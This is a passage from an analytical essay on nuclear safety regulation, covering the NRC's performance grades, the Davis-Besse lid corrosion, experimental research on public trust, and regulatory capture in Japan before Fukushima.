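6. The NRC posts the colors on its website, with the data and inspection reports behind them.

| Color | What it means for an indicator | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Performance is in the expected range | Normal inspections |
| White | Performance is outside the expected range, but the plant still meets its safety objectives | The NRC may increase oversight |
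| Yellow | The plant still meets its objectives, with a small loss of safety margin | The NRC takes specific action |
| Red | The plant has lost a significant part of its safety margin | Strong action, possibly a shutdown |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* uses the example of Salem 2, a New Jersey reactor that had a fourth unplanned scram, or rapid shutdown. The scram indicator is the number of unplanned scrams in the past four quarters, multiplied by 7,000 and divided by the hours the reactor was running. It changes from green to white above 3. If a reactor ran for 8,000 hours, three scrams would give about 2.6, and a fourth would raise the indicator to 3.5. If everything else were green, the reactor would then move from Column 1 to Column 2, and the NRC's regional office would give it extra scrutiny. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) describes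 five columns, with headquarters becoming involved in the last two.

This was an improvement for outsiders. Someone living near Salem could look up the color, find the number behind it and see what the NRC was supposed to do next. Under the old system, they would have waited up to two years for a rating that rested largely on judgment.

A green indicator is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, however. The NRC set the threshold between green and white so that 95 percent of reactors would be green, judging by past performance. A green indicator therefore means that a plant is doing about as well as most plants did in the past. The yellow and red thresholds are mostly based on risk, but some indicators lack them because the NRC could not link those indicators to risk data. Operators collect and report the data themselves, following an industry manual, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI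 99-02 Revision 2* (2001), although NRC inspectors check the data.

The NRC also came to rely less on fines, after issuing eight times as many in 1987 as in 1978. It argued that fines often came long after the violation and cost companies much less than repairs or a shutdown. Its penalty for the Three Mile Island accident had been $155,000, because the law capped what it could collect. Under the new system, it reserved fines mostly for offenses such as retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns or deliberately misreporting information. This makes sense, because the published grades are of little use if operators falsify their figures or frighten their employees into silence.

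### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

Less than two years after the NRC introduced the new grades, workers found a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had received good grades. The ignored warning of 1977 had come from the same plant.

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel. The lid is about 6 inches of carbon steel, lined with about three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel. Control rods pass through it in tubes called nozzles. At Davis-Besse some nozzles had cracked, and leaking acid had eaten a cavity about 5 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide through the full thickness of the carbon steel. Only the lining was holding in the reactor's cooling water. GAO (2004) called the cavity the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

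One of the NRC's indicators tracks leaks from the cooling system, but this leak was too small to change the indicator's color. The resident inspectors also missed the problem, although one of them had seen a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid in 2000, according to GAO. The company found the cavity in March 2002 while repairing a nozzle. The NRC later graded the problem red and set up a special oversight panel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The grades therefore alerted the public to the danger only after the reactor had shut down.

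The NRC could have had the lid inspected sooner. In August 2001 it had asked the operators of all 69 reactors of this general type about cracked nozzles, and it wanted the 12 at highest risk inspected by December 31. By mid-November only Davis-Besse was still resisting that deadline. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown on March 30, 2002. The six other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer had all found cracks.

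After a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, investigated the agency's handling of the Davis-Besse reactor. According to his December 2002 report, reproduced in *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013), NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, and the agency's lawyers saw no legal objection. The director of the reactor regulation office wrote that without the inspections "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured." Around November 27, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. The company offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take a few other precautions.

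The next day, 12 to 16 NRC staff members discussed the offer for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people wanted the order. The second vote was on whether a nozzle failure or another serious event was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order. Nobody could give Bell any notes of the meeting or a list of attendees. The NRC did not send the company its written reasons until December 2002.

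Bell concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also thought the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe should have been enough.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), called most of Bell's findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." He replied that the original deadline had always allowed exceptions, that staff had agreed unanimously that the delay was safe, and that the cracks were within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, so he thought blaming them for it was hindsight. He accepted that they should have written down their reasons earlier.

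Meserve was right about the hindsight. A December inspection would have found the cavity only about six weeks earlier, and missing the signs of corrosion in the years before was a bigger failure, which Bell's report did not cover. But the unanimous vote is weaker evidence than Meserve suggested. The staff were unanimous only after the question changed from whether to order a shutdown to whether an accident was likely within a few weeks, and most unsafe plants would pass that second test.

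It is less clear that this was regulatory capture. FirstEnergy pressed for delay, and NRC officials told Bell that they weighed the company's costs. This is the kind of evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. However, reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the NRC's official goals, so officials could have considered those costs because their agency had told them to.

### Public confidence as an official goal

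In 2000 the NRC listed four aims for its new oversight process: to maintain safety, "enhance public confidence," work more efficiently and reduce unnecessary burden. It expected confidence to grow as its oversight became more predictable, consistent, objective and open. Predictability matters most to operators, who want to know the consequences of a violation, while people living near a plant probably care more about whether the NRC would ever shut it down.

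Davis-Besse shows how such a goal can go wrong. One NRC manager told Bell's investigators that a shutdown order would undermine confidence in the nuclear industry's ability to make the right decisions. Officials who think of confidence that way have a reason to avoid the kind of action that would show the NRC deserves it.

The NRC's goal of public confidence was hard to measure. The agency handed out feedback forms at public meetings and invited comments on the oversight process, but most people who respond to such requests have a stake in a plant or a strong opinion about it. In its strategic plan for 2004 to 2009, the NRC made openness the goal instead. Openness is easier to defend as a target because an agency controls what it publishes, but not what people believe. It can also count the documents it releases and the days of notice it gives before meetings. And an agency that is doing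 its job badly should not want the public to be confident in it.

National polls reveal little about whether these reforms changed public opinion of the NRC. The NRC's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, part of a short history that extends past 1975, cites a survey after Three Mile Island in which, for the first time, more people opposed building new reactors than favored it. The polls it describes were about nuclear power, not the agency. No national pollster appears to have asked the same question about the NRC before and after the agency began publishing grades in 2000, or before and after the discovery at Davis-Besse.

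## Research on how trust in nuclear safety is lost and regained

Polls are a poor guide to which events change trust in a regulator, so psychologists have studied how people react to invented events. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) gave 103 students 45 made-up news items about the management of a nuclear plant. Each student said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much, on a scale up to 7. The students rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the record of the archived data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

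Two psychologists at the University of Sheffield, Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, later ranked the items by average rating. These had the largest effects:

| Raised trust most | Lowered trust most |
|---|---|
| Local board with authority to close the plant | Falsified records |
| Quick response to any sign of problems | Employees drunk on the job |
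| Local advisory board | No adequate emergency plan |
| Careful training of employees | Cover-up of a problem |
| Rewards for employees who find problems | Official's lie to the government |
| Government inspector on site | Failure to tell employees about problems |

The top-ranked of the 26 favorable items was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant if they thought it unsafe. The residents who measured krypton around Three Mile Island in 1980 could publish their readings but had no such power. A government inspector on site ranked sixth, which suggests that the NRC's resident inspectors were a good choice for building trust. A year without problems ranked 23rd, operating according to regulations 25th, and giving to local charities last.

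### Why bad news might count for more

On average, a bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and a good one raised it by 3.07. Slovic called this the asymmetry of trust, meaning that people grant trust slowly but a single mistake can destroy it "in an instant."

He thought part of the reason was that bad news usually concerns a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is vague. Nobody can say how many good events there are in one day of safe operation. Bad news also attracts more attention, and newspapers may print more of it. People may also find it more believable. In Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich's experiment on food coloring, people were more inclined to trust a message saying the coloring was harmful than one saying it was safe.

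It is partly rational for trust to fall faster than it recovers. Suppose a well-run plant has a serious incident in one year out of 100 and a badly run plant has one in one year out of 10. An incident makes the odds that a plant is badly run 10 times higher. A year without one lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.1 (99 percent against 90), so it takes about 24 clean years to cancel out one incident. Someone who stopped trusting Metropolitan Edison in 1979 and still distrusted it in 1985 was not necessarily being emotional.

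The averages also depend on the choice of items. Drunken employees are stronger evidence that a plant is unsafe than careful training is that it is safe, and milder bad news would have produced a smaller gap. Slovic's study is therefore better evidence for how the items rank in their effect on trust than for the claim that trust is always easier to lose than to gain.

### Prior beliefs and the kind of news

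People in Slovic's study may have reacted strongly to bad news because it confirmed what they already thought of nuclear power. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, tested this in two surveys, one on the nuclear industry and one on the food supply. Responses depended on both the kind of news and people's initial trust in the industry. Good news about nuclear managers produced more trust among people who already trusted them, while people who distrusted the managers found bad news more informative.

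*Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news, and, as in the nuclear case, people's prior beliefs influenced how they took the news.

In the clearest test, Eiser and White wrote descriptions of six good and six bad events and told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect when the events were attributed to the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect when they were attributed to the pharmaceutical industry. Eiser and White found a similar contrast with food additives. Bad news about colorings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked them, while good news about vitamins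 tended to have a larger effect than bad news.

They also separated single events from policies. "An accident occurs at a plant in another state" is an event, while careful selection and training of employees is a policy, which gives people information about many future events at once. The table shows the average size of the change in trust, whether up or down, in Slovic's data and in a new nuclear study.

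| Kind of news | Slovic's data (scale up to 7) | New study (scale up to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Good event | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| Bad event | 5.10 | 1.55 |
| Good policy | 3.64 | 1.69 |
| Bad policy | 4.35 | 1.68 |

In both studies, a bad event had about twice the effect on trust of a good one. The gap between good and bad policies was small in Slovic's data and absent in the new study, which had only about 36 participants. Eiser and White advise organizations seeking trust to explain the policies that constrain their behavior rather than publicize individual successes. This advice seems sound as long as people believe that the organization follows its policies. Having a policy may not be enough, since the NRC had one on cracked nozzles before anyone found the hole at Davis-Besse.

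The asymmetry is therefore a tendency that depends on the industry and the news. These findings also suggest that a regulator with a good reputation can survive some bad news, since people who trust it will look for an innocent explanation. A distrusted regulator has a harder problem, because good news does less to persuade people who already distrust it.

### Shared values and past performance

People can think an agency is competent and still suspect that it cares more about the industry than about the public. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, distinguish confidence, which is based on past performance or on rules that constrain future performance, from trust, which is based on shared values and intentions. Trust in this sense is narrower than a willingness to rely on somebody's word. Either confidence or trust can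 lead people to cooperate, for example by accepting a policy.

People judge an organization's performance in light of what they think its values are. A green indicator on the NRC's website is information about performance, but anyone who believes the finding that NRC officials wanted to spare FirstEnergy a financial loss will probably look at green indicators differently, because that finding is information about the agency's values.

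The distinction between trust and confidence offers another explanation of Slovic's asymmetry. According to the review *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, Earle, Siegrist and Cvetkovich argued that confidence is fragile because one event can show that an organization has broken a standard, whereas trust based on shared values is resilient. They also argued that earlier researchers had mostly studied confidence.

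That is plausible, but the most damaging items in Slovic's list do not fit it well. A company that falsifies records fails to meet a standard and also reveals something about its values. Siegrist himself later wrote about the problem of separating the two concepts in research (*Trust and Confidence*, 2010).

Earle and Siegrist also tested the common belief that fair procedures create trust. They mailed residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland questionnaires describing how an agency had reached a decision about an environmental risk. The procedure was fair in some versions and unfair in others, and the decision either tightened controls on the hazard or kept them to a minimum.

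In Washington, a fair procedure moderately raised people's trust when the issue had little moral importance to them. When the issue was morally important to them, the fairness of the procedure had no effect, and their trust depended on the agency's decision. These people also judged the fairness of the procedure partly by its outcome. The Swiss results were mostly similar.

The American questionnaires used a different issue for each level of importance, so something else about the issues could have caused the difference. The Swiss ones used a single issue and divided readers by how much they cared about it. This avoids that problem but means comparing different sorts of people. The agreement between the two sets of results is more convincing than either alone.

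Many people who live near a damaged reactor see restarting the undamaged reactor beside it as a moral question. If the finding applies to them, a fairer hearing would have done little to reconcile opponents to the restart at Three Mile Island in 1985. Fair hearings are still worth holding because they can bring out facts and objections that regulators have missed, but regulators shouldn't expect them to produce trust where the disagreement is deepest.

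### People surveyed before and after an accident

Researchers cannot learn how people respond to a real disaster by showing them invented news. They need to have surveyed people before the disaster, which happens mostly by luck.

Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, so they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometers away. But the change was modest, and people's attitudes before the accident still strongly predicted their attitudes after it.

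*Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports on a mail survey of people in German-speaking Switzerland, conducted in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the Fukushima accident, and in October 2011. Because the same 463 people answered all three times, a change in the results cannot come from having reached different respondents, as it can when comparing two separate polls. The accident made the respondents less willing to accept nuclear power.

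According to the summary in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, another 2013 article by Visschers and Siegrist found that trust strongly affected how people saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power, both just before and just after the accident. Through those perceptions, trust also affected their acceptance of nuclear power. The direction of cause is less certain than the summary implies, because people who like nuclear power for other reasons may trust its managers as a result.

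The Swiss were also judging a distant accident for which their own regulator was not to blame. An accident in another state was among the mildest pieces of bad news on Slovic's list, ranking 15th of 19. The panel therefore shows how trust holds up when a plant fails abroad, but it is much weaker evidence about people in Japan, whose own regulator had approved the plant.

The panel's last survey came only seven months after the accident. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* describes a survey conducted three years after Fukushima in an area the same researchers had studied before. Most measures of perceived risk had partly recovered, and acceptance had recovered strongly among the people whose acceptance had fallen most. But people were more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident and much less tolerant of incidents, which a national poll about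 nuclear power in general would have missed.

Trust can also return faster than the asymmetry suggests. In Britain, trust in the organizations that manage the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, during a period of bad publicity, and then rose sharply by 2002, according to *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*. However, biotechnology had not caused an accident comparable to a core melt, so a nuclear regulator may need more than three years to regain trust after one.

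### Offering to be monitored

Slovic's local board raised trust more than anything else, but his item did not specify whether the company had accepted the board voluntarily or been forced to. *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) investigated whether this affects trust.

Research on trust has used an idea from economics called hostage posting, in which someone hands over something valuable that they lose if they cheat. The hostage gives them a reason to behave, no matter who suggested it. Offering it freely may also signal that they never meant to cheat.

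In the first experiment, 193 Japanese students read a real newspaper report about a piano maker that had recalled electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. They then read an invented sequel in which a committee of academics and consumer representatives would inspect the factory on demand and publish its findings, and the company would close the factory if the committee caught it deceiving anyone. Half the students read that the company had volunteered for this, and half that it had agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it. In both versions the committee found nothing wrong and disbanded. On a five-point scale, students rated the company's motives at 3.81 when it had volunteered and 2.77 when it had agreed under pressure.

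The second experiment was about a fast-food chain that had bought chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. This time 307 students rated the company before and after reading, and some read a version without monitoring. In every version the chain changed its supplier.

| | Voluntary monitoring | Imposed monitoring | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating of the company's motives | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
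| Change in rating of its ability | −0.12 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Willingness to eat there afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Voluntary monitoring restored the company's reputation almost completely, but imposed monitoring with the same inspections and penalty did not help significantly more than no monitoring.

The bottom row complicates this, because students were just as willing to eat at the restaurant when the monitoring was imposed as when it was voluntary. Nakayachi and Watabe suggest that factors such as taste and convenience could have hidden a difference. But students who read about imposed monitoring were more willing to eat there than those who read about none, so the measure was not too crude to detect a difference. It is unclear why they were more willing, since they did not expect fewer future incidents.

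In the third experiment, a student received 500 yen in real money and decided how much to hand to a partner, who was secretly one of the experimenters. The partner would take the money to another room, where it would triple, and could then either return to share everything equally or leave with it. If the student handed over all 500 yen, it would become 1,500. Adding the partner's own 500 would make 2,000, so each would get 1,000 if the partner returned.

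Before the decision, the partner left a wallet and phone behind, either voluntarily or at the experimenter's request. This made running off with the money unprofitable in both cases, and students handed over about the same amount. The experimenter then pretended to have made a mistake and restarted the game with nothing left behind. Students now handed over more than before if the partner had volunteered, and less if the partner had been asked. With 43 students, the difference was only just statistically significant, but it is harder to dismiss than questionnaire ratings because the students could lose money.

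This suggests that a nuclear regulator's rules may do little for an operator's reputation, because people know the operator has to follow them. Nakayachi and Watabe give the example of Japanese beef. After officials found a cow with mad cow disease, the government greatly tightened inspections, but many consumers kept avoiding beef for a long time.

After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry voluntarily set up its own inspections through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But it kept the ratings secret, so the public could not see what a plant stood to lose by doing badly. The piano maker's committee, by contrast, published its findings and could close the factory.

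An organization can volunteer for inspection only before someone demands it, which after a serious accident may leave it a few days. It also needs to be competent, because inviting inspectors in and then failing the inspection leaves it worse off. The offer worked best on people who already liked the company, and near a plant like Three Mile Island those people would have needed the least persuading.

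### Openness and admitted mistakes

A regulator can be right or wrong when it warns of a danger or gives the all-clear. Eiser and White asked 64 people how each of these four outcomes would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant, both when the managers were open about it and when they were not. Each participant rated all eight combinations on a scale from −3 to +3.

Openness had a large effect on trust, which rose by 0.22 on average when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. Whether they had been right made no significant difference, because people did not mind false alarms. Managers who shut down the plant and warned residents of a danger that turned out to be a false alarm from a faulty warning system gained more trust than managers who openly reported a real danger.

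Trust fell by far the most when managers missed a danger and did not disclose it. It fell much less when they admitted in a press release to wrongly ignoring corrosion in a storage tank, even though this had led to a toxic release. Eiser and White conclude that people are fairly tolerant of serious mistakes if the organization admits them.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that companies keep more trust by admitting mistakes than by hiding them. Participants knew about the undisclosed mistakes because the researchers told them. A real manager will also consider the chance that nobody ever finds out. If admitting a mistake lowers trust by one unit and an exposed cover-up lowers it by three, silence loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. Whistleblowers, inspectors and public records raise that chance, so they make honesty more attractive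 even to a company that cares only about its reputation.

In *Trust and Risk Communication in High‐Risk Organizations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) gave 393 student nurses different accounts of how openly managers communicated about risks at work. Open communication raised trust in the managers, but by less than a lack of it lowered trust. People may think they are owed openness, in which case an agency gets little credit for it.

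Eiser and White tested only the admission of mistakes, not the admission of uncertainty in advance, but they do explain why uncertainty matters for nuclear safety. When engineers multiply several uncertain failure rates, as they do in a probabilistic risk assessment, the uncertainty can grow at every step. A regulator that gives the public a single figure hides this, while one that gives an honest range may seem not to know whether the plant is safe. The Rasmussen report's summary gave single figures, and the NRC had to withdraw its endorsement. That is a reason to prefer a range, but it does not show how the public would have reacted to one in 1975.

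### From invented news to real regulators

Slovic, Nakayachi and Watabe, and Conchie and Burns all relied on students, who have less to lose than a parent living 6 miles from a reactor. Except for the money game, these experiments measured what people said about their trust, which may not match what they would do. For example, someone who gives a plant's managers a low rating may still stay at home in an emergency.

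The nuclear experiments asked about plant managers, not regulators. Regulators face a different problem because people may blame them for failing to detect a company's lie. Eiser and White found that one doctor's mistake lowered people's trust in doctors generally, so a bad operator could plausibly damage trust in the whole system, including the regulator.

Finally, participants usually judged one piece of news at a time. Eiser and White expect people to tolerate one false alarm but not several. At Three Mile Island, the NRC raised two false alarms in three days, first with its mistaken evacuation advice and then with the hydrogen bubble.

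## How Japan's nuclear regulator was captured before 2011

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), whose policy was to expand nuclear power. A NISA official who wanted to keep a reactor shut was therefore working against that policy.

A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), was supposed to make up for this. It belonged to the Cabinet Office and had five full-time experts picked by the government. According to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), the NSC drafted safety guidelines and oversaw NISA in what officials called a "double check," but the two bodies' responsibilities were not clearly separated.

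According to the government's inquiry into Fukushima, on the Cabinet Secretariat website, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) examined plants using the Nuclear Safety Commission's (NSC) guidelines, and the NSC reviewed NISA's work against the same guidelines. Both agencies could therefore miss a hazard that the guidelines left out. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) write in *Examining Regulatory Capture* that the NSC began within the Science and Technology Agency, which the government had set up in the 1950s to help promote nuclear power.

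Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the Diet commission (NAIIC), so his article restates its case and does not independently confirm it. Most of the evidence about NISA's conduct comes from the commission's own report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012).

### Lobbying, expertise and job moves

Ten utilities sold Japan's electricity, each with a regional monopoly. They lobbied together through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, which was so powerful politically that even the government seemed unable to open the market to competition, according to The Japan Times' *Power industry's chokehold* (2011). NAIIC found that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, used the federation to resist new safety rules and draw out negotiations. TEPCO feared that the rules would interrupt reactor operations and weaken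 its position in lawsuits.

The clearest example is the regulation of severe accidents, the kind that can melt a reactor core. In 1991 a Nuclear Safety Commission panel left precautions against them to the operators' "technical competency" and "expertise." By 2010 regulators were leaning towards making these precautions compulsory, as other countries had done, and the operators lobbied them aggressively to slow down. The precautions were still not compulsory when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

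The operators also knew more than their regulators. The full Japanese report, NAIIC's *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, describes TEPCO as using this advantage as a weapon and concludes that the roles of regulator and regulated had been reversed.

People also moved between business and government. The Washington Times (2011) gives the example of Tokio Kano, who joined TEPCO in 1957, became a leader of its nuclear unit in 1989 and ran for parliament in 1998 for a seat that went to Japan's largest business lobby. His career shows the industry's access to lawmakers, but not that anyone at NISA weakened a rule in the hope of a job. NAIIC was also worried about moves within government. An official who expects to return to METI has a reason not to upset it. NAIIC wanted the next regulator to apply a "no-return rule" without exception, so that officials could not go back to the ministries they came from.

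### The case for ignoring a total loss of power

After a reactor shuts down, it still needs electricity to run most of its cooling pumps. The power normally comes from the grid, with diesel generators as a backup. If both fail, which is called a station blackout, the plant must rely on batteries and a few systems that need little power.

In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) held that operators did not need to plan for a long blackout, because a blackout was unlikely and the plants could withstand one for long enough. The National Diet's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) found that the NSC had asked the operators to write the justification for this position. NAIIC got the evidence only by using its legal power to demand documents, after several ordinary requests had failed.

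The English summary of NAIIC's report blames NISA for this, while the Japanese text blames the NSC. If the date is correct, the Japanese version must be right, because NISA did not exist until 2001.

NISA later used similar reasoning. After a plant in Taiwan suffered a blackout, a member of the NSC raised the issue with a NISA official. The official replied that Japanese reactors could last at least five to eight hours without power, depending on the type, and that power cuts on the Japanese grid usually lasted about 30 minutes. The NSC did not pursue the issue.

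The 30-minute figure reflected ordinary power cuts. Suppose a hypothetical plant loses the grid once in 10 years and each of its two diesel generators fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a blackout happens once in 100,000 years. But if an earthquake and tsunami knock out the grid and both generators together once in 1,000 years, blackouts are about 100 times more common. Such common-cause failures had also been a problem for the Rasmussen report in the 1970s.

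After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare equipment and training for a complete loss of power, in a measure known as B.5.b. NISA learned of the measure but did not tell the operators. NAIIC thinks the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed it on and TEPCO had adopted it. Some of the information was sensitive for security reasons, which may explain some of the secrecy. Lobbying is a poor explanation, since the operators could hardly have lobbied against a measure they had not seen.

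### The tsunami warnings and the earthquake check

The tsunami case is better documented because prosecutors later investigated TEPCO's managers. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* reconstructs the company's decisions from court testimony and interviews. The table combines his account with NAIIC's.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2002 | The Japan Society of Civil Engineers publishes a method for estimating tsunami heights. Estimates for Fukushima assume no major tsunami earthquake off its coast. |
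| July 2002 | A government earthquake research body warns that one could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. |
| 2006 | NISA and TEPCO both know that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that a smaller one could still disable the seawater pumps and damage the core. |
| September 2006 | The NSC revises its earthquake guide. NISA tells operators to check existing plants against it, including for tsunamis. |
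| Spring 2008 | A TEPCO contractor calculates that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters. The site is 10 meters above the sea. |
| July 31, 2008 | TEPCO's deputy nuclear chief, Sakae Muto, keeps the old design height and asks for more research. |
| June 2009 | The final report on the earthquake check is due. TEPCO has not finished it and internally moves the date to January 2016. |
| March 2011 | TEPCO has not carried out any of the required earthquake reinforcement on reactors 1 to 3. |

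NISA did not order TEPCO to prepare for a larger tsunami. It did not publish its assessment of the plant's tsunami defenses or its instructions to reconsider them, and it kept no records of either. People living near the plant therefore did not know about the delay and could not object to it. NISA had also accepted the civil engineers' method as a standard without examining it, although the power companies had been improperly involved in drawing it up.

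TEPCO's tsunami engineers had begun studying a seawall and an offshore breakwater before Muto's decision. Their manager, Makoto Takao, later testified that he "lost heart" at the meeting. A colleague saw the request for research as a way to buy time. In 2009 the group proposed a team from several departments to work on countermeasures, and the company turned that down too.

Muto's side had an argument for waiting, because the 15.7-meter figure rested on a disputed forecast about a stretch of coast with no record of such an earthquake. Masao Yoshida, who headed the nuclear asset management department in 2008 and was the plant's general manager at the time of the accident, did not think the forecast was solid enough to design for. But waiting for better evidence is reasonable only if somebody protects the plant in the meantime, for instance by moving a generator uphill. TEPCO made these decisions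 internally, so they are stronger evidence against the company than against NISA.

NISA's failure is clearer in the earthquake check because NISA had ordered the check itself. The oldest reactors had been designed for ground shaking of 265 gal, about 27 percent of the acceleration of gravity. TEPCO's interim reports assumed 600 gal. In 2009 NISA accepted the report on reactor 5, which covered the reactor building but only seven of many important pieces of safety equipment. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement but treated the work as voluntary and let TEPCO keep delaying it. TEPCO later defended its work, acknowledging that critics doubted whether the work had really started.

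### The safety myth

The Japanese authorities and power companies told the public that nuclear power was safe and that serious accidents would not happen in Japan. According to International House of Japan's *Conclusion* (2026), an independent inquiry into Fukushima called this "the trap of the absolute safety myth." After such assurances, a new seawall is hard to explain, because residents will ask what was protecting them before, as will lawyers trying to close the plant in court.

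NAIIC found that this worry influenced the regulators as much as the companies. The regulators had approved the existing plants and did not want to lose lawsuits over them. Both sides had an interest in avoiding any finding that might shut down a reactor, and in NAIIC's words they had decided that reactors "will not be stopped."

The myth also kept people near the plants from preparing for an accident. In 2006 the NSC began revising its emergency guidelines to match new international standards. Existing plans covered a zone of about 8 to 10 kilometers around each plant. The NSC feared that extra precautions would alarm residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe, and turn them against a plan to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. According to Nakagawa, in *Has Japan Overcome the Impact of Fukushima?*, NISA objected to widening the zone, and the NSC did not get the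 change adopted. The revision was unfinished in March 2011.

In 2012 NAIIC surveyed people who had been ordered to leave their homes around Fukushima Daiichi. About half of those contacted replied, a high rate for a postal survey. Of the 10,633 respondents, fewer than 15 percent said they had received evacuation training for a nuclear accident, and fewer than 10 percent said anyone had explained that one was possible. Poor memory is unlikely to account for figures this low, though some respondents may have forgotten a leaflet or a talk by the time they answered, a year after the evacuation.

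TEPCO's managers also kept a list of risks to the nuclear business, which included losing the public's trust and running the reactors less often, but not a severe accident. TEPCO said this was because a different department handled nuclear safety. Even so, senior managers who discuss public trust without discussing accidents are likely to treat bad news as a public relations problem.

The NRC had been in a similar position in 1979, when it withdrew its endorsement of the Rasmussen report's summary. The withdrawal was embarrassing, but the summary had given odds of an accident, which a regulator can revise much more easily than a promise that there will be no accident.

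### What people already knew

Japanese people had reasons to doubt these promises well before 2011. In 2000 an employee of General Electric, which inspected TEPCO's reactors, told the ministry that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. The records concerned cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. According to the American anti-nuclear group NIRS, TEPCO had also edited videotapes to hide the repair.

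Late that year, officials gave TEPCO the informant's name, against government policy. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) attributes the leak to NISA, but NISA did not formally open until January 2001, so the officials must have belonged to its predecessor in the ministry. The public did not learn of the falsified records until August 2002. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*, TEPCO's president then admitted that the company had falsified 29 safety reports over 15 years and apologized for damaging public trust. The minister responsible for NISA said that the two-year delay was too long.

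NISA said it had needed time to protect the informant and had been unsure whether it had the right to investigate. The first excuse is hard to accept because its own officials had named him to the company. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* gives a better one, citing some sources who said NISA could not confirm the allegations at first because TEPCO had destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. NISA stayed in touch with the informant, who gave it further information.

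By the summer of 2003 TEPCO had temporarily closed all 17 of its reactors. Its chairman and president had to resign, but the company gave them advisory posts, according to Reuters Events' *Tokyo Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses*. TEPCO's investigation found that maintenance staff had avoided reporting faults because they saw it as their mission to finish inspections on schedule and get the reactors back on the grid, and because the rules about which faults they had to report were unclear.

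More falsifications came out later. TEPCO admitted faking the operation of an emergency cooling pump that failed during a 1992 government inspection at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, according to *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*, an Associated Press report in Dawn. This also reflects badly on the inspectors, who were there to test the pump and missed the deception.

In Slovic's study of plant managers, falsified records lowered trust more than any other bad news. A journalist at the trade magazine NS Energy wrote that the damage to public confidence in 2002 could "hardly be exaggerated" and noted that the affair reached into METI, but this view of public confidence was an impression, not a survey result. The NSC feared alarming residents in 2006, which suggests that officials thought many people still believed them, or at least had stopped worrying.

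After Fukushima, Kyushu Electric tried to make residents appear to support restarting reactors, according to a report in the University of Chicago's news collection *Featured Topics / 特集*. An insider exposed the scheme, too late to affect trust before the accident, but residents who learned of it had a reason to wonder about earlier meetings too. The scheme is evidence about an operator's conduct rather than NISA's.

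### Was it capture?

NAIIC called the relationship between NISA and the operators "a typical example" of regulatory capture, by which it meant that oversight had effectively ceased. But an agency can stop overseeing an industry for many reasons. To call this capture, Carpenter and Moss would also want proof that policy moved away from a clearly defined public interest, and that the industry intended this and helped to cause it.

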